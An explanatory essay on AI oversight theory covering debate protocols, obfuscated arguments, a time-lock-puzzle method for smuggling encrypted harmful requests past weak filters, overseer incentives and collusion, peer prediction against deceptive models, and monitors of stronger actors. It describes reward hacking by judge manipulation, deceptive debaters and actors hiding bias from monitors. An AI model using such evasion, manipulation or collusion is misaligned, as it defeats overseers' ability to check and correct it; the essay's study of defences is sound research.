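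For example, suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game within fifty moves. Nobody could check every line of play. But if one perfect player takes White and another takes Black, a single game settles the question, and the judge only needs to know the rules.

The judge may not have to read much of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits (yes-or-no symbols) a judge must inspect to decide correctly. When the input is a million bits long, mathematicians can't currently rule out that inspecting about 26 bits would be enough for any problem a computer can solve efficiently. Proving that some such problem needs more would be a breakthrough on an old question about the size of circuits.

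The guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge is always right about the narrow question at the end.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but not where the mistake was.

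Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a large number that mathematicians know to be composite but have not factored. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. If the debate moves on to one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits it in two again.

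Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be much of a problem, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and primality tests are reliable. They worried more about the physics arguments, which resembled honest ones. Their recipe for a dishonest argument is to choose a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, use it to support the wrong answer, and repeat. A judge who checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one error has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. The other 99 per cent of the time, the judge sees only correct steps, as they would in an honest argument.

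They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. Writing out every step in a form a human can check would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the human-readable version of a short computation by an AI may be far too long for the AI to produce.

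Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the critic's task. In their protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a question for the human. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, provided she got the direction right.

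Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that each has a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about 0.01. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice gains almost nothing from an error that she can't locate either.

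The drawback is that some good arguments lose. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. For example, if two-thirds of published studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies support it, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, $\rho$ is 100, and the same 1 per cent chance of error gives a bound of 100 per cent, so it provides no assurance.

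The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is the safer mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability because an error in it had undermined the main theorem in an earlier version. The revised theorem still has practical difficulties. Its bound on Bob's effort contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each level. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The guaranteed payoff for honesty is also small. With $\rho$ at 4 and three levels, it is 1/256 on a scale from −1 to 1, so developers would need many debates to distinguish it from noise.

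*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later simplified the rules. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim to pursue. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies agree, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she counts as agreeing, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed one at random. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run of the debate, in which the human answers one question, has at least a one in 64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 runs raise that chance to 95 per cent.

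In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier protocol guaranteed Bob success only on average, and his strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box, which returns correct answers but can't be inspected.

### When the judge is wrong

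*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the judge is always right. In its model, the debaters never see the true answers, so they have to learn from the judge's verdicts. For any constant $d$ greater than 1, there are cases in which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of $d\times k$ mistakes if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In an ordinary setting, a learner who sees the labels directly can keep the number of additional mistakes close to $k$.

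If $d$ is 10, the 200 or so wrong verdicts that a 2 per cent limit allows in a round of 10,000 could lead to 2,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues constructed these as worst cases, and a typical debate may produce far fewer mistakes. But they show that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in what the model learns. Competition also isn't always the best use of a judge, since Lechner and colleagues found cases in which cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after only a fixed number of mistakes, while opposed debaters can't learn them at all.

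Debaters can make the judge more likely to reach wrong verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate, lists "good human input" as an assumption. The humans, or models that simulate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. A commenter on the sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths, and thought they would more likely compete to manipulate the judge.

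Marie_DB, who co-wrote the sketch, accepted that this was a reasonable worry and was unsure whether honesty would win in practice. She replied that a debate which keeps narrowing down gives honesty a better chance than an ordinary debate does, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency or manipulative move and can't hide it among many other claims. The sketch also assumes that the debaters are not extremely superhuman.

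Barnes and Christiano's experience gives this reply some support, because they found rules that counter several kinds of manipulation. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since. When every claim was true but the overall impression was false, the opponent could challenge the impression. The savings letter with the loss in a table on page three is this second kind of deception, so an opponent could have stopped it.

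However, the narrowing has to end with a question for the judge, such as whether a retired teacher would understand "net asset value per unit" in the savings letter. That question leaves some room to manipulate the judge, though less than the whole letter does, and a much stronger debater might need very little. The proofs can't settle this because they assume the judge's answer depends only on the question, whereas a manipulated judge's answer also depends on how someone presents it.

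In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a model as judge, a model that argued alone learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic and then a rebuttal substantially improved a weakened judge's accuracy, nearly to that of the standard judge with a critic and no rebuttal. But the critic slowed the manipulation without stopping it, and the weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on, at about the same rate as the standard judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found smaller gains when the judge was less capable than when the judge hadn't seen the relevant text. An overseer facing stronger models has both problems, and only trials with human judges can measure how people cope.

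Christiano's early proposal has a cruder defence, which lets the employer call a tie and drop the idea without rewarding team B. He expected team B to try emotional appeals, threats and claims that a flaw was serious but too subtle to explain. Calling a tie suits alignment data quite well, since leaving out a doubtful example usually does less harm than including a wrong one. But a critic who can force ties at will can decide which subjects the data leaves out.

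### Filters weaker than the model

Overseers can't read everything, so developers often put an automatic filter that uses little compute in front of a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which encrypts a message so that anyone can read it, but only after roughly a set amount of computing.

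In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another number, $N$. Start with 2, let $N$ be 77, and square ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this. Ten squarings give $2^{1024}$, and because $(7-1)\times(11-1)=60$, multiples of 60 can be dropped from the exponent. That leaves $2^4$, which is 16. With a huge $N$ and millions of squarings, the person who set the puzzle knows the factors and can find the answer almost at once, while everybody else has to do the squarings one by one.

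The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices of wording. The encrypted request looks like random digits, so the attacker uses it to make those choices instead. The resulting prompt might be an ordinary question about gardening. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

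The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that the filter's designers can test the model's behaviour but not inspect its internals, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the digits. Ball and colleagues argue that the limit on the filter's running time is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to align the filter. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a much more powerful filter fails.

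They concede that a model built to decode hidden puzzles is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the result applies to ordinary models.

The prompt theorem shows even less about human review. The disguised prompt fools a filter that sees only the prompt, but in adversarial training the judge also reads the response. If a prompt disguised as a gardening question produces instructions for a bomb, a person will notice. A reviewer can also take longer than the model did, or use tools that examine its internals, and the theorem covers neither case.

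Another of their theorems is closer to the overseer's problem. It covers outputs whose harm appears only in their consequences, and it holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. If a person with a computer can do no more than an efficient program can, the theorem applies to that person too. But Ball and colleagues chose their definition of harm to fit the construction. They count an output as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. The theorem shows that undetectable harm of this kind is possible, but not how often real models would produce something like it or how often people would miss it.

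## Mechanism design for honest and attentive oversight

The theory of debate assumes that the judge looks carefully and reports what they find. But overseers paid per label have a reason to skim, and those who care how the model turns out have a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules and payments so that self-interested people would choose a desired behaviour.

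### The inspection game

In a market for alignment data, a prompt-writer can work honestly or cheat by presenting a worthless submission as a discovery. An overseer can check the submission or approve it without checking. Economists call this an inspection game. Compared with working honestly, a prompt-writer who cheats gains $g$ if undetected and loses $L$ if caught. Checking takes time and effort worth $c$ to the overseer and detects cheating with probability $q$. The overseer earns $R$ for catching a cheat.

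If the overseer checked everything and the checks worked well, the prompt-writer would stop cheating. The overseer would then find nothing and stop checking, which would make cheating worthwhile again. So at the Nash equilibrium both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

Let $m$ be the share of submissions that are cheats and $k$ the share that the overseer checks. A check brings in $mqR$ on average and costs $c$, so the overseer is indifferent when

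$$m=\frac{c}{Rq}$$

The overseer catches a cheat with probability $kq$. The prompt-writer is indifferent when $(1-kq)\,g=kq\,L$, which gives

$$kq=\frac{g}{g+L}$$

The amount of cheating therefore depends on the overseer's payoffs, and the amount of checking depends on the cheater's. With $g=1$, $L=4$, $c=1$ and $R=10$, the results are:

| Chance that a check detects a cheat ($q$) | Submissions that are cheats | Submissions checked | Submissions that are undetected cheats |
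|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 85% |

A more capable attacker lowers $q$, because its cheats are harder to spot. The decline is gradual until $q$ reaches 0.2. Below 0.2, even constant checking catches too few cheats to deter the attacker, so every submission is a cheat. Below 0.1, the overseer has no reason to check.

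Increasing the penalty mostly fails to keep bad submissions out of the data. If $L$ rises from 4 to 9, the overseer needs to catch only 10 per cent of cheats to deter the prompt-writer, instead of 20. At $q=0.9$, the checking rate falls from 22 per cent to 11, while the cheating rate stays at 11 per cent. Since the overseer catches fewer cheats, the share of bad submissions in the data rises slightly, from 8.9 per cent to 10. A larger penalty helps against a very strong attacker, because constant checking works until $q$ falls to 0.1, rather than 0.2.

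### Making it worth checking

A larger payment for catches reduces cheating. To keep undetected cheats below 2 per cent of the data, $R$ would have to be about 44 times the cost of a check at $q=0.9$, and 133 times at $q=0.3$. This needn't cost more on average, because catches become rarer as the payment grows, and at equilibrium the payments only just cover the cost of checking. But overseers would go longer between payments, and a small stake might run out before the next one.

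Developers can also plant errors, much as Aurelius tests its judges on control cases. If 12 per cent of submissions contain a planted error, and the overseer can't tell these submissions from the rest, checking is always worthwhile at $q=0.9$, so the overseer always checks and real cheating stops. At $q=0.3$, a third of submissions would need to contain a planted error. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the overseer could do a quick check that finds only the planted ones. Developers may not be able to write such errors if the attacker is more capable than they are.

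All of this assumes that the overseer and the prompt-writer don't make deals. Once the overseer has caught the prompt-writer cheating, the prompt-writer would pay up to $g+L$ to prevent a report. With the original numbers, the largest bribe is 5, which the overseer would refuse because reporting pays 10. If the penalty were 20, the bribe could be as high as 21, so heavy penalties also encourage bribery. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a remedy that the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974, which is to pay enforcers enough to make collusion irrational.

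But paying overseers too much encourages a different fraud. With $L=4$ and $R=10$, a prompt-writer can submit an obvious cheat and lose 4, while the overseer spends 1 to check it and collects 10. They split the remaining 5. Even if checks catch every cheat, ruling out both deals requires $R$ to lie between $L+g$ and $L+c$, which is possible only if the gain from a successful cheat, $g$, is no more than the cost of a check, $c$.

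### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues apply this reasoning to two language models, a solver and an auditor. The solver answers a question or abstains, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and don't claim that either model thinks about rewards.

Their basic model has the same kind of equilibrium as the inspection game, with an added penalty for an auditor who challenges a correct answer. If an audit costs 1, a catch pays 10 and the auditor never misses, the solver misbehaves 10 per cent of the time. A fine of 2 for false alarms raises that to 25 per cent, because it makes the auditor more reluctant to challenge.

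They also argue that fixed rewards won't keep training at a good outcome. Ideally the solver would behave well and the auditor would rarely need to act, but if the auditor stops acting, the solver can profit from misbehaving. So they let the rewards change during training.

They tested this on programming problems with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test it expects the program to fail or abstains. Trusted tests then establish whether the program was correct. The developers assign a value of 1 to a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to a caught error, 0.1 to an abstention by the solver, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a missed error.

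Those numbers describe what the developers want, and the training rewards are only a means to it. A controller chooses among eight reward tables over 80 rounds. In each round, it trains the solver and then the auditor on one table, measures the result by the developers' values, and picks the next table. It favours tables that have done well recently but still tries those it has less data on.

The solver's rate of wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, fell from 62 per cent to 29 per cent on held-out problems. The best of the three main comparison methods ended at 60 per cent, so the solver's final rate was 52 per cent lower in relative terms. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so a second run could easily change the exact figure.

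Much of the gain came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer the held-out problems it had abstained on, it got 86 per cent of them wrong, compared with 58 per cent across all the problems, so it had learned fairly well when to abstain. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave wrong programs 57 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for a solver trained with an auditor on a simple right-or-wrong reward. But it abstained so often there that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the untrained model by the developers' own values.

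In one comparison run with a fixed reward table, the auditor was abstaining from checking 99.7 per cent of the time just over halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little to catch. That fits the theory, but about 60 per cent of the solver's programs on held-out problems were still wrong. The auditor might instead have stopped checking because it was bad at writing tests that expose errors, which would mean a low $q$.

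Agarwal and colleagues also propose a protocol for questions that no test can settle. A judge, who could be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share $\rho$ of those it doesn't. Neither model knows in advance which answers the judge will see. If the auditor also loses $P$ whenever the judge finds an error it missed, then in the terms of the inspection game the cheating rate becomes

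$$m=\frac{c}{q(R+\rho P)}$$

With $R=10$, reviewing one answer in ten and setting a fine of 100 would halve the cheating rate. Random review also protects against collusion, because an auditor that agrees to stay silent can't hide every error from the judge. This protection depends on the judge recognising the errors.

### The process that settles disputes

A LessWrong commenter objected that many alignment methods already work well if developers can assume a perfect, moderately resource-intensive way to check whether an answer is right. The commenter argued that the hard part is getting good behaviour where nobody can check, which requires thinking about how training generalises or about something like moral character.

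Elad Hazan, one of the paper's authors, replied that alignment is a more general problem than assessing an individual's ethics, and that moral character is a product of social pressure and evolution. His reply defends incentives as a way of shaping behaviour but doesn't explain where reliable verdicts would come from.

The paper's appendix gives a better answer because it allows for a judge who makes mistakes. Let $t$ be the probability that the judge rejects a wrong answer and $f$ the probability that the judge rejects a right one. If cheating raises the solver's payoff by 1 and a rejection lowers it by 5, the audit rate needed to deter cheating is $0.2/(t-f)$, ignoring the solver's honest mistakes. A judge who rejects 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones needs to audit a quarter of cases. Many human judges would meet this modest requirement on ordinary questions.

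However, a capable attacker can reduce the difference between $t$ and $f$. If the judge condemns 50 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones, the formula gives an audit rate of 200 per cent, which is impossible. Developers could compensate by at least doubling the penalty, but the solver would then also lose more when the judge condemned a right answer. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, no penalty is large enough. The commenter's objection is therefore correct if the attacker can fool the judge at will, but too strong if the judge is merely unreliable.

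### Paying reviewers according to what their colleagues report

Some payment schemes reward honesty without anyone having to determine who was right. Unlike paying for agreement, these schemes need not penalize a lone dissenter. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives an example in which the dissenter does best by telling the truth.

Suppose the savings letter is equally likely to be honest or misleading, and two reviewers read it separately. Neither finds anything wrong if it's honest, but if it's misleading, exactly one of them, chosen at random, spots the trick. A reviewer who spots the trick therefore knows that the other missed it. A reviewer who finds nothing should infer a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing.

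Each report implies a prediction about the other reviewer. Bergemann and colleagues score that prediction with a rule under which people do best, on average, by giving their real probabilities:

| A reviewer's report | The other reports nothing | The other reports a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Found a trick | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer who has spotted the trick scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for staying silent. A reviewer who has found nothing and says so has a two-thirds chance of scoring 7/9 and a one-third chance of scoring 1/9, for an expected score of 5/9. Inventing a trick would lower that expected score to 1/3. In both cases, an honest report scores 2/9 more on average than a dishonest one.

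Larger scores can outweigh a reviewer's own interests. If getting the letter approved is worth 1 to the reviewer who spotted the trick, multiplying all the scores by 5 makes telling the truth worth 10/9, which is more than 1. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when agents with different private information also have different beliefs about one another, large enough rewards can induce any behaviour the agents are capable of. They present this as a theoretical benchmark. Rewards for an AI can be as large as the designer likes because they are only numbers in training, but human reviewers have to be paid in money.

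The scheme also requires the designer to know what each kind of reviewer believes about the others. It rewards honest reports even when they are wrong. If the trick fools both reviewers, both truthfully report that they found nothing, and each scores 7/9.

The two reviewers can also score 7/9 every time by agreeing never to report a trick. That is about 17 per cent more than the 2/3 that honest reviewers average, and it lets every misleading letter through. But the deal is unstable, because either reviewer could score 1 by reporting a trick. It would hold only if the reviewers trusted each other or could punish a betrayal, and this condition is easy to meet if one person controls both accounts.

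### Peer prediction with a small model

Peer prediction is the general name for paying people for reports that help to predict other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it on language models, and they avoid the need to know everyone's beliefs in advance. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after reading it. The second participant's score is

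$$\log \Pr(\text{first answer}\mid\text{second answer})-\log \Pr(\text{first answer})$$

If the expert's estimate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it falls from 20 to 10 per cent, about −0.69. The idea is that a participant who understands the question can help the expert predict even the mistakes of others, while a deceptive answer misleads the expert.

When all the participants and experts start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for people whose beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and experts from the same population. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, and that neither learning another person's answer nor switching to another person's beliefs can change any probability by more than a factor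 of 2.7. To be 95 per cent sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the theorem requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

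Peer prediction also became better at separating honest models from deceptive ones as the size gap between the expert and the participants grew. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't answer the question itself has to rely on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

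This is the most encouraging result here for weak overseers, but it depends on the subject. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the less accurate models tended to score higher. Judging whether a letter would mislead a retired teacher is probably more like answering a humanities question than a mathematical one.

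The theorems cover a single participant who lies while everyone else is honest. In an experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, participants did better by deceiving than by being honest once at least two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant on average still did better by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive. The incentive to be honest was surprisingly robust in that case, but the deceptive models were following prompts to deceive, and a group that agreed on one false story might do better.

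### A weak monitor over a stronger actor

Developers can let a weak monitor control what a stronger model may do, instead of scoring reports. Bergemann and colleagues compare several ways of doing this in a simple model. In the savings letter example, let $\theta$ be how reassuring the letter ought to be, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human's loss is the squared distance between the letter's actual level and $\theta$. The preferred level is $\theta + b$ for the actor, the model that writes the letter, and $\theta + w$ for the monitor. Only the actor observes $\theta$, but the monitor does observe $b$.

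When $b=0.4$ and $w=0.1$, a monitor that can only approve the actor or replace it with a fixed letter at 0.5 approves the actor, and the human loses 0.16. The human would lose only 0.083 with the fixed letter, but the monitor's bias makes it choose the actor.

If the monitor can set a permitted range, it caps the letter at 0.8. The actor still overshoots by 0.4 when $\theta$ is low, but the cap restrains it when $\theta$ is high, and the human loses 0.088. If the monitor can set the actor's rewards, it subtracts 0.6 from the actor's reward for each unit of reassurance. The actor then overshoots by only 0.1, the amount the monitor wants, and the human loses 0.01.

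Bergemann and colleagues go further and remove the effect of the monitor's bias without knowing $w$. They need only an upper limit on its size, such as 0.1. The monitor chooses from a menu with one reward schedule for each possible bias of the actor. The schedule for a bias of 0.4 deducts 0.8 per unit, which cancels that bias exactly. Each schedule also permits two absurd letters, at 1.6 and −0.6, and sets their rewards so that the actor gains by writing one only when the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule.

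An honest monitor picks the schedule for 0.4, the actor writes the letter at $\theta$, and the human loses nothing. The monitor would prefer the letter to be 0.1 more reassuring, so it might pick the schedule for 0.3. This produces the letter it wants whenever $\theta$ is below 0.9. Above 0.9, however, the actor jumps to 1.6, which raises the monitor's average loss from 0.01 to 0.03, so the monitor does better to choose honestly.

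However, all these results assume that the monitor sees the actor's bias correctly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the monitor could learn this bias by reading the actor's reasoning, but a capable actor might hide it there too. The last column below gives the human's loss if the actor manages to appear unbiased.

| The monitor's power | Human's loss if the monitor sees the real bias of 0.4 | Human's loss if the monitor sees a bias of 0 |
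|---|---|---|
| None (fixed letter) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Approve or reject | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Set a permitted range | 0.088 | 0.16 |
| Set rewards freely | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Choose from the menu | 0 | 0.36 |

The two methods that do best when the monitor is accurate do worst when it is deceived. The menu does worst of all because the absurd letters meant to punish a dishonest monitor also appear when an honest monitor makes a mistake, which leaves the human worse off. Asking the actor about itself may not help either. Bergemann and colleagues show, in a simplified case, that if more capable agents are also more biased, the designer can do no better than to permit them all the same actions, whatever they report.

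The menu also fails if the actor and monitor can make a deal. The monitor picks the schedule for 0.3, the actor promises not to write the absurd letters, and both are better off than under honest oversight.

Two actors can sometimes expose each other's biases without a monitor. Bergemann and colleagues reward each actor according to the difference between their actions. If one has a bias of 0.4 and the other −0.4, and the designer knows only that the two are equal and opposite, the rewards can bring both letters to within 0.04 of $\theta$, or closer if the designer chooses. But if the designer is wrong and both actors have a bias of 0.4, they would write identical letters 0.4 too high, even without colluding, and the rewards would not correct the error.

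### Overseers who exaggerate

Human overseers may know how good an answer is and still misreport its quality to influence what the model learns. A rule for combining their reports is strategy-proof if no overseer can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Suppose five overseers rate from 0 to 100 how reassuring the savings letter should be, and their honest ratings are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. A reward model that minimises squared error learns the mean, 40. The overseer who prefers 60 can report 100 instead and move the mean to 48. Overseers who prefer a lower number and expect this have a reason to exaggerate downwards, and the data stops reflecting what people think.

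A reward model that minimises absolute error learns the median, which is also 40 here. The overseer who prefers 60 can't raise it by reporting 100, and reporting less than 40 could only lower it. This makes the median strategy-proof, as long as each overseer has one favourite point on the scale and likes answers less the further they are from it. But if people may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategy-proof voting rule that leaves every outcome possible and doesn't use chance must let one person decide.

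Strategy-proofness has a drawback even on a single scale. If three overseers want 0 and two want 100, the median is 0, which gives the minority's preference no weight, while the mean is 40. The median also does not protect overseers from manipulation. If an attacker has persuaded three of the five that retired people would rather not hear about losses, those three will report their new opinions honestly and the median will move.

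The median resists small groups of colluders fairly well. If the overseers who prefer 50 and 60 both report 100, the median stays at 40. But three of the five acting together can move it to any value, and someone who already has those two on their side needs to bribe only the middle overseer.

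## Theory of keeping a participant's stake from being drained

Payment rules can make honest checking worthwhile on average, but an average is no help to an overseer who has already run out of stake. The gambler's ruin, an old problem in probability theory, gives the odds of that happening. A defender and an attacker bet one unit on each round at even stakes, and they play until one of them has nothing left. Suppose the defender starts with $a$ units, the two players have $N$ units between them, and the defender wins each round with probability $p$. With $r=(1-p)/p$, the chance that the defender loses everything is

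$$\frac{r^{a}-r^{N}}{1-r^{N}}$$

or $1-a/N$ if every round is fair. For a defender with 10 units and an attacker with 100, the results are:

| Rounds the defender wins | Chance that the defender loses everything |
|---|---|
| 45% | Almost certain |
| 50% | 91% |
| 51% | 67% |
| 55% | 13% |

A defender with a small stake will probably go broke even if it wins 51 per cent of rounds. At 55 per cent, the attacker's wealth hardly matters, because the risk of going broke would be 13 per cent even if the attacker had unlimited money. The risk then depends on how many losses the defender can absorb. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the defender needs a stake of about 23 units at 55 per cent and 115 units at 51 per cent.

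Smaller bets have the same effect as a larger stake. If a defender who wins 55 per cent of rounds bets half a unit at a time instead of one, the risk of losing the whole stake falls from 13 per cent to about 2. If the rounds are fair, the size of the bet makes no difference to that risk. At 45 per cent, small bets only postpone the loss: ten units last about 100 rounds on average with bets of one unit, and about 1,000 with bets of a tenth. The attacker can also choose the subject of the submissions, so an overseer who judges 95 per cent of ordinary submissions correctly may see only the kind they judge correctly 45 per cent of the time.

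Overseers can still lose their whole stake even if, as McCaffrey points out, Aurelius is not a zero-sum game. If the system itself pays and slashes overseers, they are betting against unlimited funds, and at fair odds they will eventually lose everything. The odds also depend on the size of the penalty. If a wrong verdict costs four times what a right one earns, an overseer has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even.

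A system could instead take a fixed share of whatever stake the overseer has left, so the stake never reaches zero. Suppose a right verdict adds 10 per cent to the stake and a wrong one removes 10 per cent. An overseer who is right in 550 of 1,000 rounds ends with about 150 times their original stake. One who is right in 500 ends with less than 1 per cent of it, and one who is right in 450 ends with less than a millionth. If votes are proportional to stake, the last overseer has no say in practice.

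### Influence that grows with accuracy

Another approach is to limit how much harm each participant can do. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami summarise the influence limiter, an algorithm they had published a year earlier. They designed it for websites that use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. A seller can attack such a site by creating many false accounts, known as sybils, to praise its own products.

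Each rating moves the site's prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the site can calculate whether the earlier rating made its prediction better or worse. The influence limiter gives each rater an allowance, $B$, and updates it after every item:

$$B_{\text{new}}=B_{\text{old}}+(\text{error before the rating}-\text{error after the rating})$$

The site scales down each rating's effect so that the error can't grow by more than the rater's allowance. Every allowance starts at $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of false accounts the site is designed to withstand and $c$ is the most net damage they may do in total. An attacker can build up an account's allowance with good ratings and use it for bad ones, but the account's harm can exceed its earlier benefit by at most $c/n$, so $n$ accounts together can't exceed $c$. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does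 best by rating honestly.

Suppose the site can tolerate one unit of damage from 1,000 false accounts. An honest newcomer then starts with an allowance of 0.001, because the site can't yet tell them from an attacker. A rater with a larger allowance can move predictions further and so earn more, so allowances grow rather like compound interest. If an honest rater's allowance grows by 10 per cent with each item, it takes 73 items to reach one unit. To keep the same damage limit against a million false accounts, the site would have to start everyone at 0.000001, and the same growth would take 145 items.

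During this time, the site discards most of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that it discards information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ at most from each honest rater in total. They also proved that any system with the same protection must discard about that much in the worst case, because an informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system has to ignore everybody to be safe.

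Resistance to manipulation also depends on how ratings are combined. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that common methods based on a user's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar ratings, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes of algorithm they call linear and asymptotically linear were relatively robust.

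The influence limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses one rating to distort later predictions. It also needs the user's own rating as feedback. In alignment data, that feedback would have to be a trusted verdict that arrives later. If the source of the verdict is fooled, the compound growth that rewards accurate raters helps the attacker instead. For example, a reviewer might spot the table on page three of the savings letter and move the prediction towards "misleading". If the trusted verdict is that the letter was honest, this reviewer loses allowance, so their next objection counts for less, and the reviewers who missed the trick may gain allowance.

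### Learning whom to rely on

The influence limiter works best when the same raters give information about many of a user's decisions. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a large community whose members rarely meet the same person twice. In each round, two randomly chosen users may interact or decline. If they interact, each gets a payoff between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. Otherwise, they get nothing. For overseers, an interaction could mean relying on a label someone else supplied.

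The aim is for honest users to do nearly as well as if they had interacted only with one another from the start. The system doesn't know who is honest, and manipulators may be in the majority. It keeps a number $P_{ab}$ for every pair of users, which is the probability that it lets $a$ and $b$ interact. Each of these starts at 1, and after every round the system updates them:

$$P_{ab}\leftarrow P_{ab}-C_{ab}P_{ab}+J_{ab}(1-P_{ab})$$

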